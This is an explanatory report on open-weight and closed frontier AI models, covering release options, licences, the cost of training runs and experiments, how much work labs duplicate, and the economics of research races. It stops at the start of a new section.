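# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: repeated training costs, distillation and the safety of public weights

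## What is an open-weight frontier model, and how does it differ from a closed release?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and offers the model only as a service, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Few organisations can afford to make one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

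Companies that train frontier models duplicate much of each other's work, and a published model could spare others part of that expense. But nobody can recall a model once other people have copies, so a dangerous one would stay in circulation. How much each point matters depends on what a developer releases with the weights and what it gives up.

### Making a frontier model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. It does this by converting the tokens to numbers and passing them through many layers of multiplication by its weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more probable. According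 to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Post-training supplies that habit. Developers fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts, which may be answers that a human rater preferred or code that passed its tests. Some developers also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Because post-training is separate from pretraining, a developer can go back and do more of it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, did so in 2026. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro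 Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

People then use the model by sending it requests, and it computes replies without changing its weights. This is called inference.

All of these stages consume compute, a loose word for computing power and the hardware that supplies it. One measure is the GPU-hour, a single GPU working for one hour. Another is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, a simple rule gives the compute for a training run:

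training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For this purpose, the number of parameters is the number of weights. The 6 is roughly how many operations each weight requires per token during training. The model multiplies by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because it is dense and Meta published the figures. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported using about 31 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That works out to about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the chip's theoretical peak. On 16,000 chips, the training would take around 80 days of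 continuous running.

Most of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. They send each token through only part of the network, so the rule uses the number of active parameters instead of the total. NVIDIA lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, so a training token takes about 27 times less compute than it would in a dense model of that size. All the weights must still fit in memory, since any of them may be needed at any moment. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The weights alone would fill twenty GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so not everyone who can download the model can run it at home. Smaller open-weight models need much less hardware. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* reports that the larger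 of the two OpenAI published in 2025 fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU and the smaller on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### From internal use to full publication

Developers have more options than open-weight or closed release. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. The five below merge some of theirs and add release to selected customers, which has become important since their paper.

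| Release | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly, and perhaps not even learn that the model exists | Everything |
| Selected customers | Send requests, if invited | Who has access and for what purpose, as well as all the controls of a public service |
| Public service | Send requests through an app or from other software; sometimes pay for fine-tuning on the provider's servers | Filters, monitoring, account bans, price, updates and withdrawal |
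| Open weights | Run the model in private, examine its internals, fine-tune it, pass on copies | The licence terms, its own hosted version, and what it publishes next |
| Fully open | All of that, and also study the training data and repeat or alter the training | The same as with open weights |

In April 2026, Anthropic offered a model named Mythos Preview by invitation only, on the ground that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history of the field by the software consultancy Scott Logic, says that Anthropic put the same model on general release two months later as Fable, with added safeguards. Three days after that, Anthropic took Fable offline because the US government believed that users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic could withdraw the model because it had not released the weights.

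Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close an open one. They list gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release among the controls that the developer loses. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own large models, the GLM series. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual misuse, but it does not remove the copies that people have already made. The provider of a closed model can also correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

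ChatGPT is a system that combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and content filters, whereas an open-weight download contains only the model. The download includes any caution that post-training has built into the weights, though further training can remove it. The filters, monitoring and account bans remain on the provider's servers, so anyone who wants these safeguards around an open-weight model has to build them.

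### Why "open source" is often the wrong word

Journalists and companies often describe downloadable models as open source. In software, the term means that the author publishes the source code, the human-readable text of a program, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Weights are a poor match for source code because they are the product of training. The nearest equivalent is the training data and code, which few developers publish. Even most providers of open-weight models do not fully reveal their training data (Fortune, 2026).

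People can study and modify a model using its weights, even without the training data. Scott Logic writes that nobody can study a model or easily modify it without that data, but the same essay describes how Perplexity, a search company, fine-tuned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to remove much of its reluctance to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Researchers also study how models work from the weights alone. But without the data and the training recipe, they cannot repeat the training or check what the model learned from. Models released with their weights, data and recipe therefore have a separate name, fully open. One example is OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

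The second difficulty is that licences vary. Some open-weight models carry standard open-source licences. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, which, as GeekWire observed, left any cloud company free to offer them. Other developers write their own terms, usually with large companies in mind. In 2023 Meta let almost anyone use Llama 2 commercially but required companies with 700 million or more monthly users, in practice its biggest rivals, to get a special licence.

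Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 is a good example of current open-weight licences. It gives anyone free permission to run, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, with two conditions. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Internal use is exempt from both conditions. The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot does not call the model open source.

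Amazon's licence for Ergo, its open-weight model of December 2026, has a similar rule for hosting companies, with the same $20 million threshold, and adds an acceptable-use policy, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Such terms probably work well against cloud providers, which have customers and legal departments, but they are much weaker against someone who runs the model privately and doesn't intend to obey them.

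### Open and closed releases since 2019

OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018 with the weights and code. In 2019, it feared that GPT-2 wrote fluently enough to be misused, so it released progressively larger versions over nine months before publishing the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access. A major reason for the change was that training at that scale was expensive. By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, closed release was the normal way to offer a leading model.

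Meta moved toward open weights, partly by accident. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers, and within about a week someone leaked them to the public. The leak suggests that sharing weights only with a chosen group, an option not shown in the table above, is a fragile arrangement. Outside developers quickly got the model running on laptops and trained chatbots from it. Meta then chose to release weights publicly, starting with Llama 2 later that year, which it released for commercial use, and continuing with larger versions.

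In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 performed about as well on several benchmarks as OpenAI's closed model o1, which was only a few months old. Until then, open models had seemed likely to stay further behind closed ones. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether leading AI would keep needing so many chips. That same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

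The open releases of 2026 have been much larger. In a comparison that the analyst firm RedMonk published in May, DeepSeek's V4 Pro led the open models on a widely used test of software repair. Z.AI released GLM 5.2, with 753 billion parameters, in June under the permissive MIT licence, and has since replaced it with GLM 5.3. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model until then. Moonshot offered it only through its own platform for eleven days before publishing the weights. It released K3.1 Pro in much the same way, first as a service and then, in early November, as a download. Nvidia, whose chips most of the others train on, has its own open-weight series, which includes the recent Nemotron 3 Ultra. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a mixture-of-experts model for programming and office tasks. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026)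 gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

American developers keep their models closed far more often than Chinese developers do. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) covered 42 American models, 64% of them closed, and 17 Chinese models, all with downloadable weights. (RedMonk calls any model with a standard open-source licence "fully open", whether or not the developer published its data.) The sample spans several years and includes only models with comparable benchmark scores, so it is a rough guide to what companies do now. Ergo has also added to the American open-weight models. In the comparison table that Amazon (2026) published with it, the other open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Inkling 2 Small from the American start-up Thinking Machines, as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and France's Mistral Large 4. The closed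 models in the table all come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Several companies release both open-weight and closed models. Google keeps its main Gemini models closed and publishes the weights of smaller models named Gemma. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss but offers its GPT-6 models only as a service. Anthropic has published no Claude weights. On Amazon's own software engineering benchmark, the best closed model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, passed 85.3% of tasks, and the best open-weight model, Ergo, passed 65.4%.

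## How much computing do AI companies spend repeating each other's work?

The models in Amazon's comparison come from at least nine companies, and each company paid for its own training. Some of that work is duplicated, because a new base model starts from random weights and every developer that trains one has to pay to teach it grammar, common facts and the popular programming languages.

When people quote the cost of a model, they usually mean the final training run, which produces the released model, but this run is the smaller part of the expense. Beforehand, the developer tests ideas on small models, compares mixtures of training data, generates artificial data, abandons runs that go wrong and trains some models that it never releases. The computing used for this work is called development compute, and most published figures leave it out. For example, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison,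 Smith and Strubell, 2026) points out that Meta's environmental figures for its Llama models cover only the final runs.

A lab that downloads someone else's model can save money by skipping most of a final training run, but it may still run nearly all of its own experiments.

### How three companies divided their spending

AI companies rarely disclose how they use their compute. The best estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their research compute between final training runs and development. Research compute excludes the computing that serves customers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to final runs. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.AI, final runs took 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3%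 of $216 million, respectively.

The totals for the Chinese companies are fairly reliable, because both had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Each total covers twelve months, ending in September 2025 for MiniMax and June 2025 for Z.AI. Denain and Wu compared each total with the models the company released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, since a company pays for training some months before the launch.

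OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI estimated it from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, when figures for the last quarter were still projections. According to the reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%.

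The cost of the final runs is an estimate for all three companies. Denain and Wu mostly started from the FLOP that each model's training required and converted them to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The bracket gives the number of useful operations one GPU performs in an hour, so dividing by it gives GPU-hours. They used a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure for Nvidia's H800. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that training achieves in practice, and they put it at 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

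For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the formula gives $46 million with high utilisation and cheap GPUs, and $213 million with low utilisation and expensive ones. To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu calculated the result 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges.

For GPT-4.5, the largest item in OpenAI's final runs, Epoch knew more about the computers than about the FLOP. It estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With the same range of hourly prices, the lowest values give a cost of $130 million and the highest give nearly $1.2 billion. The real uncertainty is smaller but still large, since the number of chips, the number of days and the hourly price are unlikely all to be at the same end of their ranges.

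Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Even that is probably too low, because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.AI's share may be too high, because its total counts only computing bought from other companies, not hardware it owns. The article also gives the utilisation for reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs.

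Final training runs would make up half of the total only if most of these uncertainties resolved in the same direction. The general finding that development costs more than final runs is much more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Olmo 3 and Moshi

Two smaller developers have allowed a direct count of their computing. One is the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the fully open Olmo models. Morrison and colleagues used its records for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which reasons at length first. The final training runs for all these models took 1.49 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, and development took another 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total.

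| Stage of Olmo 3's training | GPU-hours, final runs and development | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

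Mid-training is a shorter continuation of pretraining on more carefully chosen data. The final runs used little compute, but the institute tried many recipes before settling on one. In an earlier study of Olmo models, which mostly covered pretraining, Morrison and other colleagues found that development took only about half of the compute. They attribute the larger share for Olmo 3 to its additional training stages. A developer that only pretrains a model goes through one main round of trial and error, whereas Olmo 3 needed at least six.

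Reasoning models also add to the computing required because, in reinforcement learning, the model has to write out its attempts before the developer can reward them. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per attempt. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the Instruct model of the same size. Most of that energy went into generating the attempts, and the GPUs that adjusted the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for more text.

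The 82.2% leaves out some development work, for which the institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips to generate and filter training data. An hour on those chips is not comparable with an hour on an H100, but the energy used can be compared. The whole project consumed about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, of which the final runs accounted for 1.9, or 16%.

| Olmo 3 | Carbon dioxide equivalent (tonnes) | Water (thousand litres) |
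|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 647 | 2,512 |
| Development | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Data generation | 675 | 2,621 |
| Manufacture of the hardware | 172 | 40 |
| Total | about 4,251 | about 15,887 |

The total carbon emissions are about what 847 American homes cause in a year through their electricity use. Power stations used nearly all the water, because the data centre's own cooling runs in a closed loop. Morrison and colleagues calculated these figures by measuring the GPUs' power draw and roughly doubling it to account for the rest of the servers and the building. The figures for manufacturing are much rougher because chip makers do not publish the data.

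Morrison and colleagues' figure of 82.2% falls within the 77% to 90% that Denain and Wu found for companies. The agreement is encouraging because one study counted GPU-hours and the other worked back from company accounts. It does not extend to the number of operations performed. Experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than a final run, so they perform fewer operations per GPU-hour. Development would therefore account for a smaller share of operations than of GPU-hours, and the gap between development and final runs would be smaller in FLOP. Morrison and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that the gap would be even larger.

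The other direct count is for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations in real time. The French laboratory Kyutai built it in nine months and gave its logs to outside researchers. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that the project took about 3 million GPU-hours, less than 4% of them for the final runs. Designing and tuning the model took 71%, failed runs 10% and debugging almost 4%.

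Another 11% of the compute went to safety analyses and ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a model to see how much it contributes. This was about three times as much as the final training used. Kyutai did most of this work after finishing the model, partly to support the claims in its research paper.

Kyutai discarded 1,472 of the 3,534 runs in its detailed logs, or 42%, but most of these failures cost little because it usually stopped them early. Better monitoring could save some of the 10% spent on failed runs, but most of the money went to experiments that worked as intended and helped Kyutai choose a design.

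Moshi's final run took such a small share of the compute mainly because the design was new. The share was 3.9% for pretraining Moshi's main speech model, compared with 15.5% for Helium, the ordinary text model that Kyutai had to train as a starting point. Helium's share is close to the figure for Olmo 3. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that text models take less compute to develop because their makers can draw on years of earlier results, including scaling laws, which let a developer predict from small models how a large one will perform. Developers of ordinary language models therefore already share a good deal of research, and without it each of them would presumably need more compute.

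Kyutai was also a new laboratory, so its records start near the beginning of its research. An established lab builds on knowledge from earlier projects, but the accounts for its latest model leave out the work that produced that knowledge, so development seems to have taken fewer resources than it did.

Moshi used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, less than half as much as Olmo 3. Its emissions were 319 tonnes, less than a tenth of Olmo 3's, but it used more water, about 19 million litres. France gets much of its electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which emit little carbon but consume a lot of water. Carbon and water figures therefore depend heavily on where a developer trains its models, so energy or GPU-hours are a better guide to how much work it repeats.

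### What frontier developers spend in 2026

Spending on frontier AI has grown well beyond the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. The newest figures are company-wide and do not show the cost of any one model.

Epoch AI estimated, based on OpenAI's projections, that the company spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. GPT-5, released that year, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, but the total for developing it was probably higher because OpenAI was spending so much more on experiments. Comparing only the final runs would leave out those experiments and suggest that OpenAI's flagship model had become cheaper to make. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

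According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Its total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.45 billion on research compute in those six months, more than in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023.

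A tenth of such sums may no longer be a good estimate of what the final runs cost, because that share comes from OpenAI in 2024. Longer reinforcement learning could have raised the share of spending that goes to final runs. AI agents that help with research have probably lowered it, since running them counts as development compute. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling about every month.

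### What five labs could save by sharing

A simplified example shows how much the answer depends on the experiments. Suppose five labs each spend $5 billion a year on research compute, a tenth of it on final runs. Together they would spend $25 billion a year. Epoch AI placed five labs at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, and $5 billion is what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

Now suppose that one lab trains a model and the other four use it. If they share only the result of the final run, each of the four saves $0.5 billion. The total saving is $2 billion, or 8%. If the four also give up all their own research and rely on the first lab's, each saves the full $5 billion, and the total comes to $20 billion, or 80%. In general, if each of the four drops a fraction *d* of its own development work,

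saving = 4 × ($0.5 billion + *d* × $4.5 billion)

| Development work that each of the four labs drops | Total saving | Share of the $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 8% |
| A quarter | $6.5 billion | 26% |
| Half | $11 billion | 44% |
| Three quarters | $15.5 billion | 62% |
| All | $20 billion | 80% |

The 8% depends on the assumption that final runs account for a tenth of spending. If the share were 22.6%, as at MiniMax, sharing only the final run would save about $4.5 billion, or 18%. The 80% wouldn't change, because one of the five labs would still have to do the work.

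A lab that adopts a shared base model would save an amount between these two extremes, depending on how much of its own research it drops. For Olmo 3, pretraining and mid-training, including all their experiments, took 79% of GPU-hours. A lab that adopted a finished base model, stopped all such work and kept its full post-training programme would save about that share of its compute. If four of the five labs did this and their compute were divided in the same way as Olmo 3's, they would save around $15.7 billion, or 63% of the five labs' total.

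That is probably too hopeful for frontier labs. Reinforcement learning took 17% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, and Morrison and colleagues expect its share to grow, so a shared base would replace a smaller part of the work. A lab may also keep most of its pretraining research going so that it can train its own base model again next year. If it adopts the shared base only to release a product sooner, it would save slightly less than the 8% in the first row of the table, because it still has to do its own post-training.

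The amount of repeated work also depends on what the first lab publishes. If it releases only the weights, other labs can avoid repeating the final training run, but they do not learn which data mixtures it tried and rejected. A fully open release, which includes the data and the training recipe, lets them skip more of the experiments, and they could skip still more if the lab also published its failed attempts.

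All these percentages refer to research compute. Labs that shared a model would still each have to pay for the computing that serves their customers. According to Epoch's figures, research was about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so even the 80% saving would cut total compute spending by about 48% at a lab with a similar split.

### How much of the work is really the same?

The 80% in the last row of the table is an upper limit, because it assumes that every experiment in four of the labs repeats one in the fifth, and labs also try different things. Nobody appears to have measured the overlap. Denain and Wu, Morrison and colleagues, and López-Rauhut and colleagues all counted how much developers spent on experiments, but not how much of it went to experiments that another developer also ran.

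There is some indirect evidence, but it is weak. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the frontier can learn what works from publications, rumours and the behaviour of the leading models, so it should be able to skip many experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Z.AI is also behind the frontier, but its share is not much above OpenAI's. Denain and Wu say that three companies are too few to settle the question. If they are right about the mechanism, the companies that follow already avoid much repetition, and the most expensive overlap is among the leaders, who work on the same problems at the same time without sharing their results.

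Measuring the overlap would require records of individual training runs, including failed ones, from at least two labs. The records would need to give each run's date, GPU-hours, model size, data and result, and the question it was meant to answer. Kyutai's logs show that a lab can reconstruct much of this information afterwards.

Deciding which runs duplicate each other would take judgement. Two labs that test the same data filter on similar models have clearly done the same work. The overlap is less clear when the models differ in design, because a result from one may not hold for the other. Dates also matter, because a lab could have skipped an experiment only if another lab already had the answer. Even duplicate runs are not necessarily wasted, because the second lab may catch the first one's mistake.

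In Kyutai's detailed logs, 13% of the runs, or about 460, used 89% of the compute. So an auditor with access to two labs' records could probably get a fair estimate of how much compute went to duplicated work by comparing only the largest runs.

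## Is repeated training wasteful?

Two labs working on the same problem are more likely to solve it than one, and they usually solve it sooner. Afterwards they compete for customers. Repeated work is wasteful only when it costs more than these benefits are worth, so even if two labs used half their compute on the same experiments, half the money would not necessarily be wasted. Economists have studied this trade-off since long before language models existed.

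### A race for one prize

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled research as a race between *n* identical firms. Each firm decides once how much to spend. The money buys a rate of success, *h*, and the firm that succeeds first takes the whole prize. The average wait for the discovery is

expected wait = 1 ÷ (*n* × *h*)

As rivals join, each firm spends less, because it is less likely to win. But *n* × *h* still rises, so the discovery comes earlier. Loury found that each firm still spends too much, because some of its spending only improves its chance of beating the others, which is worth nothing to society. He also found that too many firms enter, because a newcomer ignores how much it lowers everyone else's chances.

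Suppose five AI labs are looking for the same breakthrough, such as a much cheaper way to train models, and each has an independent 30% chance of finding it this year. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%.

| Labs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Added by the last lab | Each lab's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points | 30% |
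| 2 | 51% | 21 points | 26% |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points | 22% |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points | 19% |
| 5 | 83% | 7 points | 17% |

The last column assumes that when several labs succeed, each is equally likely to be first. The fifth lab adds only 7 percentage points to the chance of a breakthrough, but has a 17% chance of being first. If the breakthrough is worth $10 billion, the lab should be willing to spend up to $1.66 billion on an attempt worth $0.72 billion to society.

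This calculation uses Loury's assumption that the breakthrough is worth the same to society as to the winner. If it is worth more than about 2.3 times as much to society, the fifth attempt is worthwhile at any price the lab would pay.

A single organisation could also try the five approaches one after another and stop when one worked. It would have the same 83% chance of success and pay for about 2.8 attempts on average instead of five. But at one attempt a year, it might need five years, so some of the money that rival labs spend on parallel work goes towards getting a result sooner.

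### How well the race describes AI companies

AI companies do not compete for a single prize. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4, which had been clearly ahead of all others a little over a year earlier. A lab that finishes second still has a product to sell, so its spending isn't lost the way a losing firm's is in Loury's model. But many of its customers might otherwise have bought from the first lab, so the second lab can have a reason to enter even if it adds little.

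Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Loury's model and a similar one by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) both reduce research to a single investment choice. But real labs keep watching each other and adjusting. Korinek and Vipra point out that OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a rival's model took first place on a popular leaderboard.

Loury's assumption that firms can enter the race by spending money fits better. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. The assumption that firms learn nothing from each other's research probably fits worst.

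### Learning from rivals and taking their customers

Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring The Social Return To R&D*, studied both duplication and learning. Leaving aside a term for new ideas that replace old ones, their equation for the production of ideas is

new ideas = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the resources that go into research, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling research produces less than twice as many new ideas, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With a λ of 0.5, for example, it would produce 41% more new ideas. Jones and Williams call this the "stepping on toes" effect. If φ is above 0, existing ideas make new ones easier to find, which they call "standing on shoulders".

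Even allowing for duplication, they concluded that the best level of R&D spending would be at least two to four times the actual level. Their 1997 working paper put it at more than four times, based on a return to society of about 30% from R&D and a private return of 7% from ordinary capital.

A firm's research can also hurt other firms by taking their customers. In 2013, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found a way to separate this effect from the effect of firms learning from each other's research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018) for 1,985 American firms, with data up to 2015. They used patents to measure how similar two firms' technology was, and sales by industry to measure how much the firms competed. For each firm, they added up all other firms' R&D twice, weighting it first by similarity of technology and then by overlap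 in sales.

R&D by firms with similar technology raised a firm's market value and productivity. R&D by competitors lowered its market value and had almost no effect on its productivity. The benefit of learning from other firms' R&D was larger than the harm from competition. Lucking and colleagues estimated that an additional dollar of R&D returned 57.7% to society but only 13.6% to the firm that spent it.

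It is hard to say how far this applies to AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same technology and sell to many of the same customers, so each would count almost fully in both of the other's sums. An average across American industry doesn't show which effect is stronger between them. Patents are also a poor guide to companies that protect their methods mainly through secrecy.

A high return means that society would gain from more research in total, but it doesn't show that labs divide the work well. Society would also gain if labs stopped repeating each other's experiments and spent the same money on new ones.

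### Are the labs' attempts independent?

The 83% in the example holds only if the labs try different ideas. If all five try the same idea, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 30%. If both cases are equally likely, the overall chance is about 57%, and the four extra labs add 27 percentage points instead of 53.

Models from different labs make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which makes these figures less reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on a leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from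 the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them.

The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns. But shared errors are only weak evidence about breakthroughs. All the labs train on large parts of the public internet, so their models could make the same errors even if the researchers were testing quite different ideas.

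A common base model would increase the similarity. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that models fine-tuned from the same base model had correlated performance, particularly when their fine-tuning data were similar. Computer scientists call the general problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal version to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same errors. If every employer in a city screens applicants with the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects cannot get a second opinion by applying elsewhere.

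*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that security flaws in a large model may also pass to every student distilled from it. An attacker who finds a trick that works on the large model could then try it on hundreds of products whose makers believe they are using different models.

Sharing a model also helps here, since more people examine it and can warn each other about its flaws. In open-source software, users also share the cost of fixing them. Lambert (2026) argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* that this works less well for AI, where the model's developer bears almost all the cost. Once the developer publishes a fixed base model, every company that built on the old one has to redo its fine-tuning.

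This is a good reason to have more than one base model, but each additional one adds less benefit. In the example, three independent labs already provide 66% of the possible 83%.

### Does price competition need separate training?

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the classic case against duplication with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and competition would push the price down until neither owner could recover the cost of building. Similarly, one copy of a trained model's weights can serve any number of users, given enough chips. Korinek and Vipra point out that it is therefore ideal to distribute an existing model for free.

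But if only one company trained frontier models, it could charge what it liked. AI prices have fallen quickly while several companies have competed. Korinek and Vipra reported that OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, although better technology must account for some of that. They described the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of producing one more unit.

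Open-weight models add to the competitive pressure on closed labs. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares MiniMax M2.5, which costs $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $25. Claude's customers evidently think the better model is worth paying for, but Anthropic would lose more of them to cheaper models if it raised the price much further.

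Public weights make some of this competition possible without repeated training, because many companies can host the same model and undercut each other. They do less to hold down the price of the best models, because that requires a second developer near the frontier. Goldstein and Salib argue that such developers can match the leaders about six months later at a fraction of the cost. They also think a little market power may be useful, since a company that expects no profit from a breakthrough has little reason to pay for the research.

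### How ideas already spread between labs

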